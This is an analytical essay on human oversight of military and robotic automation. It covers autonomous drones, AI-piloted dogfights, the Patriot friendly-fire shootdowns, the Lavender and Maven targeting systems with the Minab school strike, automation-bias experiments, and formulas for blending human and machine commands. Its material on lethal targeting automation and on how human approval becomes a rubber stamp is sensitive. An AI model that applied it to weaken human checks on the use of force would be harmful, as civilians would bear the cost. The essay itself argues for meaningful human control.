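In October 2026 Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, claimed that such drones had become common. UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* reports that he said Ukraine detects dozens of them a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector. The same caution applies to this count, because a drone that flies silently and follows landmarks may be searching for a target or heading for one that a person chose, and the two look alike from the ground.

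### The X-62A: a program flies and a pilot can take over

In a crewed aircraft, someone aboard can hand control to software and take it back without a radio link. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested this arrangement in the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force had modified so that software could make it handle like other aircraft. Programs that had learned to fight in simulation first flew the X-62A in December 2022. In September 2023, one of them flew it in dogfights over California against a human pilot in another F-16.

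The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks in which the aircraft flew at each other nose to nose. The two came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The program flew the manoeuvres. Safety pilots aboard had the means and full authority to disable it during the dogfight, but took no part in flying unless they did.

DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots never needed to switch the program off during the dogfights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the whole series of 21 flights.

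A count of zero interventions in 21 flights would be encouraging, but it goes beyond what DARPA claimed, and 21 flights are few. If each flight had the same independent chance *p* of needing an intervention, the probability that none of the 21 needed one would be (1 − *p*)²¹. This stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 13%, so a count of zero would be compatible with an intervention on one flight in eight. The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful, because the engineers kept changing the software.

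The count depends on the safety pilots as well as the program, because a cautious pilot would take over at distances that a bolder one would accept. If 1,200 miles per hour was the speed at which the aircraft closed on each other, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A pilot who waited until the aircraft were that close to judge whether the program was turning away would have had almost no time to act, so the safety of a pass depended largely on limits that the testers had set before it began.

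DARPA's programme measured trust separately, in other flights. Researchers at the University of Iowa put sensors in the cockpit of an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer. The pilot in the rear seat managed a simulated air battle while a program appeared to fly the plane, but a safety pilot in the front seat was moving the controls as the program directed. The researchers compared the time the rear pilot spent looking out of the window, presumably to check on the flying, with the time spent on the battle. A pilot who stops looking out is relying on the program. The comparison captures that reliance well, but it does not show whether the reliance is justified.

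In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A during a mock dogfight. The Associated Press reported that he had seen enough to trust the program to decide whether to launch weapons in war. The ride gave him some evidence about how the program manoeuvres, but very little about whether it can identify which aircraft it should shoot down, since the testers had already specified the opponent.

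### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Uncrewed fighters have no safety pilot and again depend on a communications link. Two American prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025, respectively. Both belong to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which aims to build uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. According to an August 2026 article in Small Wars Journal, the programme seeks to automate sensing and coordination while people keep the final decision to use force.

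Aircraft from two other countries went further and shot down targets in tests. In late November 2025, Turkey's Kızılelma hit a jet-powered target drone with an air-to-air missile. In December, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia, did the same.

According to Boeing, a crewed F/A-18F fighter found and tracked the target in the Ghost Bat test and shared the data. The Ghost Bat moved into position by itself, and an operator aboard a third aircraft, an E-7A radar plane, authorised the shot. This worked over a test range with intact links, but if an enemy jammed the connection to the E-7A, the Ghost Bat would be unable to fire unless its owners had allowed it to do so without permission.

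### When the person lacks the picture

A handover back to a person can fail even when the controls work, because the person must first know what is going on, which psychologists call having situation awareness. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gave advice or made the decisions, and then made the system fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more control beforehand lost less situation awareness, and the researchers attributed the loss mainly to the shift from actively working on a problem to passively watching.

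Air France Flight 447 is the best-known case in aviation of an autopilot handing control back to the crew. In June 2009, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but one pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. French investigators found that the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing 228 people.

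That crew was trained, was sitting in the cockpit and had minutes to work out what had happened. A drone pilot whose video returns five seconds before impact has to recognise the place, find the target, see who is standing near it and decide whether to break off, and five seconds is probably too short for that.

Judging by the navigation experiment, keeping pilots involved while the machine flies should help, but it takes up some of the attention that automation was meant to free. The X-62A's safety pilots could watch one aircraft continuously because they had no other job, but a person responsible for ten drones cannot watch each one that way.

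### When the machine has an old order

When control passes from a person to a machine during an attack, the machine may keep following an instruction that the person would no longer give. This is more likely when the instruction is older and the scene can change quickly.

If a drone locks on to its target at 500 metres and flies at 100 km/h, it hits 18 seconds after the order. Near Chasiv Yar, according to Glavcom, about ten minutes passed between the order and the start of autonomous action. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was 14 kilometres from the front line, so a drone flying at an assumed 100 km/h would have needed more than eight minutes to reach it from the front, and longer from a launch site further back. Customers can arrive at a petrol station and leave in that time, and operators without a link to the drone would not have known.

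An expert in the UNN report warns that if a drone flies 200 kilometres on its own, an error along the way could make it a danger to friendly forces or civilians. At 150 km/h that flight takes 80 minutes, and the attack can go wrong in that time without any malfunction. The drone may navigate perfectly to a depot that the enemy emptied an hour earlier and that local people now use as a shelter.

Orders also lose information at the handover. A pilot may mark a truck after watching soldiers load it with shells, and would no longer want to attack it if they unloaded the shells and put wounded people in the back. The lock contains only the truck's appearance and position, so the software can track the truck without error, through traffic and after the link is lost, without detecting that the pilot's reason for attacking it no longer exists.

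## Attacks that a person must approve or can stop

An attack needs the operator's consent when a human is in the loop, while a human on the loop can only veto it. Engineers also call these designs management by consent and management by exception.

### When nobody answers

An attentive operator with plenty of time can get the same result from either design. The difference appears when the operator does nothing.

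| | Consent | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result if the operator does nothing | No attack | The attack goes ahead |
| What silence may mean | The operator refused, has not decided, missed the request or lost the link | The operator agreed, has not decided, missed the warning or lost the link |
| Result of running out of time | The target may escape, or an incoming missile may hit | The operator can no longer stop the attack |

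Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day, 100 of which are wrong, and the operator has time to check 600. The operator approves every right target they check and catches 80% of the wrong ones. If the wrong targets are evenly spread, the operator checks 60 of them, catches 48 and lets 12 through. If each attack needs the operator's consent, the 400 unchecked proposals lapse, leaving 552 attacks, 12 of them on wrong targets. If attacks go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, those 400 go ahead too, which makes 952 attacks, 52 of them on wrong targets.

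Requiring a person's consent also prevents 360 attacks on correct targets. An army that is bombing depots can return to them the next day, but for a battery under missile fire, 360 missed attacks could let 360 missiles through. The Cipher Brief therefore recommends requiring consent for slow, high-stakes decisions and letting supervised machines handle urgent defence against mass attacks.

The advantage of consent disappears if the operator approves the last 400 proposals without reading them. The result is then the same as under veto, with 952 attacks and 52 mistakes, although the log shows a human decision for every target. Under veto, the operator makes no log entry after examining a target and agreeing, and none while asleep, so the log doesn't show which happened.

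An operator who must consent to an attack can take as long as the target stays put, while one who can only veto it may have to act before a countdown set by the designer runs out. If the countdown lasts 10 seconds, an operator who needs 12 seconds to recognise a mistake will be too late to stop the attack.

*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared consent, veto and manual control in a simulation. Twelve people managed one, two or four drones in a search for targets. The software's advice was always right for one group and right 95% of the time for the other, and nobody knew which group they were in. Consent had some clear performance advantages over veto and manual control. However, the study was small, and the participants were not under real attack.

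### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can operate in semi-automatic or automatic mode, according to a history published by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. In semi-automatic mode, the crew orders each launch, while in automatic mode, the system launches unless the crew stops it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

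On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado began its descent while returning to its base in Kuwait. Its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them, according to the Royal Air Force inquiry summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

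The crew had about a minute to decide. They could send an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The computer already counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so its absence gave the crew little independent evidence.

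The battery also lacked other checks. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of air traffic. The inquiry thought this picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply.

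The crew launched, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have saved the aircraft. But the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a missile.

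On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. According to the official summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. This agreement made all of the operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The article does not give the total time the operators had, and the summary did not explain why they mistook a plane for a faster missile.

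Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives a different account of the end in *Army of None* (2018). He writes that the order was only to ready the launchers, and that the missiles then launched by themselves because the battery was in automatic mode. If so, people who thought the launch still required their consent could only veto it, and did not know that they needed to.

Agreement between several operators is strong evidence only if they make mistakes independently. If each of three operators has an independent 1% chance of mistaking a plane for a missile, all three will do so one time in a million. If their mistakes all come from the same software flaw, the chance that all three are wrong is still 1%. The batteries and the command centre used the same kind of system and shared their reports, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

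### Rare missiles and trusting crews

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an assessment for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that two of the 11 targets US Patriot units engaged in Iraq, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. This is a share of engagements, not the share of aircraft that Patriot mistook for missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,500 sorties.

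Even a low error rate can make many alarms false when real missiles are rare. If Patriot had raised one false alarm per 1,000 sorties, there would have been 41 false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and a crew that fired at every alarm would have been wrong 82% of the time. The calculation is rough because some flights never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. But it shows why a rule that makes sense in a heavy missile attack can be dangerous when many friendly aircraft are flying.

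Hawley reports that operational tests had already revealed problems with how Patriot classified what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix them, and crews were not taught about them. The army's board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". An army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) gives part of the reason. Training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills operators needed to keep track of everything in the air had weakened.

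The British recommendations mostly concerned the aircraft and the airspace. They included testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off, modifying the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of every IFF failure, and closer coordination between those who planned flights and those who ran operations. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors, a fix for the unreliable encrypted IFF, and more operator control over what it called a "largely automatic" protocol. Hawley also wanted crews with more expertise, because a crew that accepts whatever the machine recommends does not supervise it effectively.

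The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists some early changes. Satellite radio improved the battalions' connection to higher headquarters, and new software identified and classified objects in the air better. Both can help a crew judge an alarm, but the better software also gives the crew more reason to trust later alarms.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

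A Patriot crew had to judge one object that seemed to be coming at them. Software like the Avengers platform in Ukraine instead proposes large numbers of targets for people to check.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation of an Israeli system called Lavender. Six intelligence officers told him that it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to armed groups, and had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the report, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

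If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been marked by mistake. Checking that a target is a man can catch a woman the software marked by mistake, but not a man it confused with somebody else. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or less than nine days without a break.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The testimony is anonymous, and one officer's 20 seconds may not have been typical. The two accounts contradict each other on whether the software identified people. Both could be accurate about the checks if the rules required an independent examination and some officers did not carry it out.

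### Maven and the first day in Iran

When the United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, it used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the American company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite pictures or drone video with a yellow box. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack in the same program. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels.

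Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

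According to Homeland Security News Wire, US Central Command, which ran the campaign, claimed that over 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. The figure is for all targets struck, not just those AI chose. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time, so it may not have proposed all of the targets.

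Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. His statement describes the authority they were assigned, but not how closely they examined each target.

Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time, according to Defense Department data cited by Military Times. The share of strikes that hit the wrong target may differ from Maven's 40% error rate, because people are supposed to check the labels, and a fixed site such as a naval base can enter the system from an intelligence file without any image recognition.

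### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Reports of the number killed range from more than 150 to 175, most of them children. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation. Most public information about the investigation comes from anonymous officials, many of whom spoke to Bloomberg.

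The school stood on land that once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed walls and entrances separating it from the military area by about 2017, and a football field and children's markings a year later. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports, citing Bloomberg, that the notes went into a system separate from the main targeting database. That database still listed the school as a military facility.

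According to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, officials said that this old classification was fed into Maven, which recommended the school as a target for the first day. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

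Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame. In October, David Petraeus, a retired general and former director of the CIA, said he believed a human had made the decision with AI's help, though this was his opinion and not a finding of the inquiry.

These accounts are largely compatible. People failed to correct a record, software reportedly recommended the site based on that record, and people went ahead with the attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school or that image recognition mistook the school for a military building.

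It is also unclear whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that American officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years, so people might have put the site on a list by hand because of its old classification. Maven could still have contributed by leaving staff less time to check targets, or by giving them the false impression that the software had already done so.

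Another reviewer might not have prevented the Minab school strike. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared older and newer satellite photos. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike?* adds that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Those teams map the civilians around a target, so they would have looked for different evidence.

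After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A source told Bloomberg that it had already found some. The function might well have caught the error at Minab, but it could also encourage the same misplaced confidence as before if reviewers assume that an unflagged target is safe to attack.

### Eighty-six seconds

A single reviewer who had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. No report shows that one person did this in the Iran campaign, so the figure is only a starting point for the arithmetic.

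With more people, the average time per target is

time per target = number of reviewers × working time of each ÷ number of targets.

The table applies this to 1,000 targets. The staffing and the division of the work are invented.

| Arrangement | Time per target |
| --- | --- |
| One reviewer works for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers each work 12 hours, one per target | 14.4 minutes |
| 20 reviewers each work 12 hours, and three check every target | 4.8 minutes for each check |
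| 20 reviewers do the same work as in the second row, then one commander approves everything within 24 hours | 14.4 minutes, then 86 seconds |
| One reviewer prepares 800 targets over 30 eight-hour days and checks 200 new ones during the 24 hours | 18 minutes for a prepared target, 7.2 minutes for a new one |

Working in parallel helps only at stages where several people share the work. If the same commander must approve every attack, that commander still has 86 seconds for each, however many analysts there are.

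Maven also reduces the number of people needed. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If each person worked 12 hours, 2,000 people could spend a combined 24 hours on each of 1,000 targets, while 20 people could spend 14.4 minutes.

That comparison exaggerates the loss of scrutiny, because much of the old work was gathering data. Drew Cukor, who founded the project behind Maven, estimated that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. On his estimate, the 24 hours would have included only 43 minutes of analysis. If software gathered all the data for the 20 people, they could spend their full 14.4 minutes on analysis, about a third of those 43 minutes.

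Earlier planning raises the average review time per target but can hide when the review took place. If analysts studied a target for ten hours in 2016 and nobody examined it in 2026, those ten hours still count towards the average, even though the site may have become a school in between. The useful measure is therefore the time a reviewer spends on current evidence shortly before the attack. Zee News relays that staff once took hours to list proposed targets and assess whether each one fitted the operation's aims, and that, before the attack on Iran, Maven helped condense much of this work into minutes.

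### How readily people defer

Giving reviewers more time will not help much if they accept the machine's answer anyway. Psychologists call relying too much on a machine's advice *automation bias*, and being too reluctant to use it *algorithm aversion*.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias and aversion to AI advice. Participants first identified aircraft as friendly or hostile by themselves. They then received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make a reviewer more deferential than no introduction.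 But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and trained officers with lives at stake may behave differently.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found stronger deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second.

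The robot's advice was random, so following it made people's answers less accurate. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time and reverses 60% of their answers when the robot disagrees, whether or not they were right. When the robot disagrees, they end up right 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random.

The participants had reason to defer to the robot, since they had only a fading memory of the image and could not look at it again. They also had no good reason to think the robot was guessing, and following a well-informed adviser would have been sensible. The result therefore does not show that people will defer as much when they can inspect the evidence. However, a reviewer who sees only a label and a set of coordinates is in a similar position to those participants.

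### When a check is real

In September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a hearing in the US Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports her concern that people who make the final decision often lack enough information, enough time or the ability to challenge the machine. This is a strong objection to treating every approval as control. It also suggests that human approval can be meaningful, since a reviewer who has all three can stop a wrong attack.

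Independent information would have given a reviewer at Minab grounds to object. The reviewer could have searched for the site or compared recent satellite images. According to Military Times, the school had its own website and was active on social media. Rechecking the database entry would only have repeated the error, much as the missing IFF reply misled both Patriot's computer and its crew.

Reviewers may also do better if they judge the evidence before they see the machine's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* by having participants judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI made participants less accurate, particularly when they received it before making their own judgement. But answering first is not enough by itself, because the participants who deferred to the random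 robot had also answered first.

A reviewer must also be able to act on a doubt. An analyst who expects a reprimand for delaying an attack may approve a target that they would otherwise question. Commanders can reduce this pressure by letting any reviewer send a target back without penalty. A Patriot crew would still be under pressure to fire, because wrongly refusing can get them killed.

A low refusal rate may mean that the proposals are good or that the reviewers are approving everything. An army can find out which in exercises by secretly inserting targets it knows to be wrong. Reviewers who reject 18 out of 20 of these are checking effectively, while those who reject only two are mostly approving targets without checking them. The test also provides error rates for calculating how much an approver changes the outcome on average. It has to resemble combat, because a reviewer who catches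 18 mistakes with ten minutes per target may catch far fewer with 86 seconds.

In air defence, it may be impossible to give the crew enough time to judge an attack. People then have to make their judgements earlier, when they set the classification criteria, the routes for friendly aircraft and the conditions for automatic mode. The Tornado's crew followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to base, but whoever wrote those procedures had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

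## Mixing human and machine commands, and measuring the mix

When a person and a machine steer the same movement together, the control system must combine their commands into one. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues sorted, 32 did this by blending the inputs. The studies below concern assistance and manipulation, not combat. People used robots to pick up cans, stack cups, drill holes or travel through a virtual forest, and no opponent tried to stop them. A drone or a boxing robot could use the same formulas, but the success rates may not carry over to a fight.

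### Averaging two commands

The basic rule is a weighted average:

*u* = (1 − α) × *u*_human + α × *u*_machine.

The command sent to the motors is *u*, and α is the machine's weight in it, from 0 to 1. At 0 the person has direct control, and at 1 the person's command has no effect. Some researchers use α for the person's weight instead, so an α of 0.8 can give most of the weight to the machine in one paper and to the person in another.

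Suppose a pilot commands a drone to turn left at 10 degrees per second while its software commands a left turn at 30. If α, the weight given to the software's command, is 0.25, the drone turns left at 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15 degrees per second.

The average of two good commands can be a bad one. If the pilot steers left around a tree and the software steers right around it equally hard, an α of 0.5 sends the drone straight into the tree.

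### Timid and aggressive assistance

Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012) used this rule to describe several older kinds of assistance with one formula, treating each as a different way of setting α. Some always gave the machine full control of one part of the motion, some let it take over near the goal, and some increased its help up to a limit.

Their own system set α by the machine's confidence, *c*, which they calculated as

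*c* = max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*).

Here *d* is the distance from the user's current position to the target the machine is heading for, and *D* is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. If *D* is one metre, confidence is 0.2 at 80 centimetres from the target and 0.8 at 20 centimetres. In the timid mode, α rose with confidence but levelled off before the machine could take control from the user. In the aggressive mode, the machine took control as soon as confidence passed a minimum.

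Eight students tried both modes, using their arm movements to steer a robot called HERB towards the farther of two objects on a table. In some tasks the machine headed for the correct object, and in others for whichever object was closest, which at first was the wrong one.

| | Machine heads for the right object | Machine heads for the wrong object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy task | Both modes about equally fast; preferences split | Timid faster and preferred |
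| Hard task | Aggressive faster for every participant, and preferred | Timid faster and preferred |

Overall, the aggressive mode took 19.4 seconds longer than the timid one, a large difference when the average task lasted about 28 seconds. But the machine was wrong in half of the task types. Aggressive assistance would look much better with a machine that rarely made mistakes, so the average is less informative than the table. The study was also small.

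The formula measures how close the target is rather than how likely the machine is to have the right one, so its confidence value rises even when the machine is approaching the wrong object. This weakness matters more in combat than in a tabletop task. If a drone set α this way, an enemy could place a decoy near its path, and the drone would take more control from the pilot as it flew towards the decoy. The students also said they could not tell from the robot's motion whether it was right, and they stopped trusting the aggressive mode after seeing it make a mistake.

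Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that α should depend on the machine's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

### Distance, direction and uncertainty

A designer can also set α by the remaining distance to a known goal. The standard version in Bowman and Zhang (2023), in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, is

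α = 1 − erf(remaining distance ÷ starting distance),

where erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve. The machine's weight is 0.16 at the start, 0.48 halfway and 0.89 when a tenth of the distance remains. The person therefore does most of the early steering, and the machine does most of the final approach.

A single α can give the machine control of every motion when the hand is close to its target in only one respect. A robot hand may be almost in the right place before the operator has begun to turn it. The machine then dominates the turning too, and an operator who wanted to grasp the object from the side finds the hand rotating to grasp it from above. Bowman and Zhang argue that operators respond to this loss of control by making large corrections when they had meant to make small ones.

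Bowman and Zhang use a separate α for each of six kinds of movement, three for position and three for rotation. For each one, the system calculates two weights, one from the robot's position and one from the position of the operator's hand. If the robot has a tenth of the way to go along one axis and the operator's hand has half, these weights are 0.89 and 0.48. The system then uses the operator's change of pace to estimate how willing they are to accept help, and sets α near 0.89 if they are willing or near 0.48 if they are not. Bowman and Zhang report better agreement between human and robot, and better task performance, than with existing methods. For a drone, this approach could let the software hold the height firmly while the pilot keeps most of the control over direction.

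These distance rules require a known goal. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers the goal from the operator's gaze and joystick movements. Twenty people used it to pick items out of a container, with six possible targets. The system rated its uncertainty from 0, when it was sure of one target, to 1, when all six seemed equally likely, and gave the person more influence as uncertainty rose. The software searched for a movement that balanced following the joystick against approaching the likely target, rather than averaging the human and machine commands directly.

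The system took an average of 2.6 seconds to reach 90% confidence in a target, and people retrieved each item in 4.4 seconds. They took 11.2 seconds with a rival method that left the steering to them until the robot was near a known goal. Early help was clearly useful in this task, but the operators had no reason to hide where they were looking or to change their minds, and the objects did not move.

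### SAPS: blending with a pretrained policy

Older assistance software usually steered towards a point. A newer kind of robot policy, called a vision-language-action model, takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements learned from many demonstrations. *SAPS* (Shared Autonomy for Policy Steering), by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), blended a person's commands with those of such a model without retraining it.

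Whenever the person leaves the controls alone, SAPS sets α to 1 and the policy does all the work. The researchers compared three rules for the moments when the person does steer:

- In *takeover*, α drops to 0 and the person has full control.
- In *equal blending*, α is 0.5.
- In *agreement-based blending*, α = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands. If both point the same way, α is almost 1. At right angles it is 0.5, and if they point in opposite directions it is almost 0, so the person prevails in a direct conflict.

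Fourteen people used a gamepad to control a simulated robot arm, and 13 of them also controlled a real one. In the simulation they put cups on plates and objects in drawers, and with the real arm they stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup.

| | Success in simulation | Success with the real arm | Time with human input, real arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% |
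| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44.3% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| Agreement-based blending | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43.0% |

With the real arm, the person and the policy together did far better than either alone, but the size of the gain depends on how poorly each did alone. The researchers chose conditions that the policy had not been trained for. Participants saw the arm only through a webcam, and a trial ended if they knocked an object over. In separate simulated tasks, an expert working alone succeeded 98.8% of the time, slightly more often than with any of the three SAPS rules. SAPS still saved the expert a lot of work, requiring input in only 11% to 30% of the steps.

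Equal blending brought no improvement in the simulation, probably because one task required a long movement in the opposite direction to the policy's. When equally strong commands point in opposite directions, an α of 0.5 cancels them out, so however hard the person pushes the stick, they can stop the arm but not reverse it. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that blending can drive the arm into an obstacle when the person and the policy choose different ways around it.

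The gripper needed its own rule, because averaging "open" and "closed" makes no sense. When the user opened or closed the real gripper, the policy could not change it back for five seconds. A weapon would need a similar exception, because software cannot average firing and not firing the way it can average two flight directions.

Takeover's success with the real arm suggests that blending may not be worth its complications. *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center et al., 2025) reports a similar result with a simulated telepresence robot, which carries a camera so that a distant user can look around. In one mode, users switched between steering and letting the robot drive itself. In the other, called shared control, the robot always drove itself, but users could shift its planned path left or right. Two experiments with 20 people each found that the modes were similarly efficient and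 that shared control did not significantly reduce workload.

Switching also makes the log easier to read than blending does. When control switches, α is always 0 or 1, so the log shows whose command the arm followed at every moment, whereas a blend may have the arm follow a command that neither partner gave.

### Why α is not the person's share of the result

If the pilot and the software both command a left turn of 20 degrees per second, the formula gives (1 − α) × 20 + α × 20 = 20 for any value of α. The drone therefore flies the same path whether the person's weight is 90% or 10%.

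Even when the commands differ, the weights do not show how much of the movement each command produced. In the earlier example, the pilot had 75% of the weight and the software 25%, and the drone turned at 15 degrees per second. Each contributed 7.5 degrees per second, because the software's command was three times as strong as the pilot's.

Removing the person's command does not show how much the person contributed either, because the result depends on how the system handles a missing command. In the earlier case, the pilot and the software both commanded a turn of 20 degrees per second, with α at 0.5. If the pilot let go of the stick, a system built like SAPS would give the software full weight, and the drone would keep turning at 20 degrees per second. A system that kept α at 0.5 and counted the missing command as zero would turn the drone at only 10 degrees per second.

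The person may also shape the machine's command, so the machine's weight can be high even when the person has chosen where to go. In Kalliokoski and colleagues' shared mode, the machine produces every steering command, which amounts to an α of 1 throughout, but the user can move the whole path to one side. Genua and colleagues' software approaches an object because the operator has been looking at it and moving towards it.

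Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, built a system that leaves even more to the person when α is 1, nominally the maximum autonomy. The machine then sets the direction of a robot arm, but the arm moves only while the user pushes the joystick, so letting go stops it. The joystick also sets the arm's speed, except very close to the goal.

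### What a log can show

Despite these problems, α is still useful because it describes the rule that combined the commands, which an investigator needs to know. The log should also record the human command, the machine command and the command the motors finally received, with a time for each. The final command can differ from the blend. *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot whose operator can press a grip button to replace the blend with their own command. Safety limits can then reduce or reject that command, and an emergency stop blocks everything.

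Such a log can produce several measures of the person's part.

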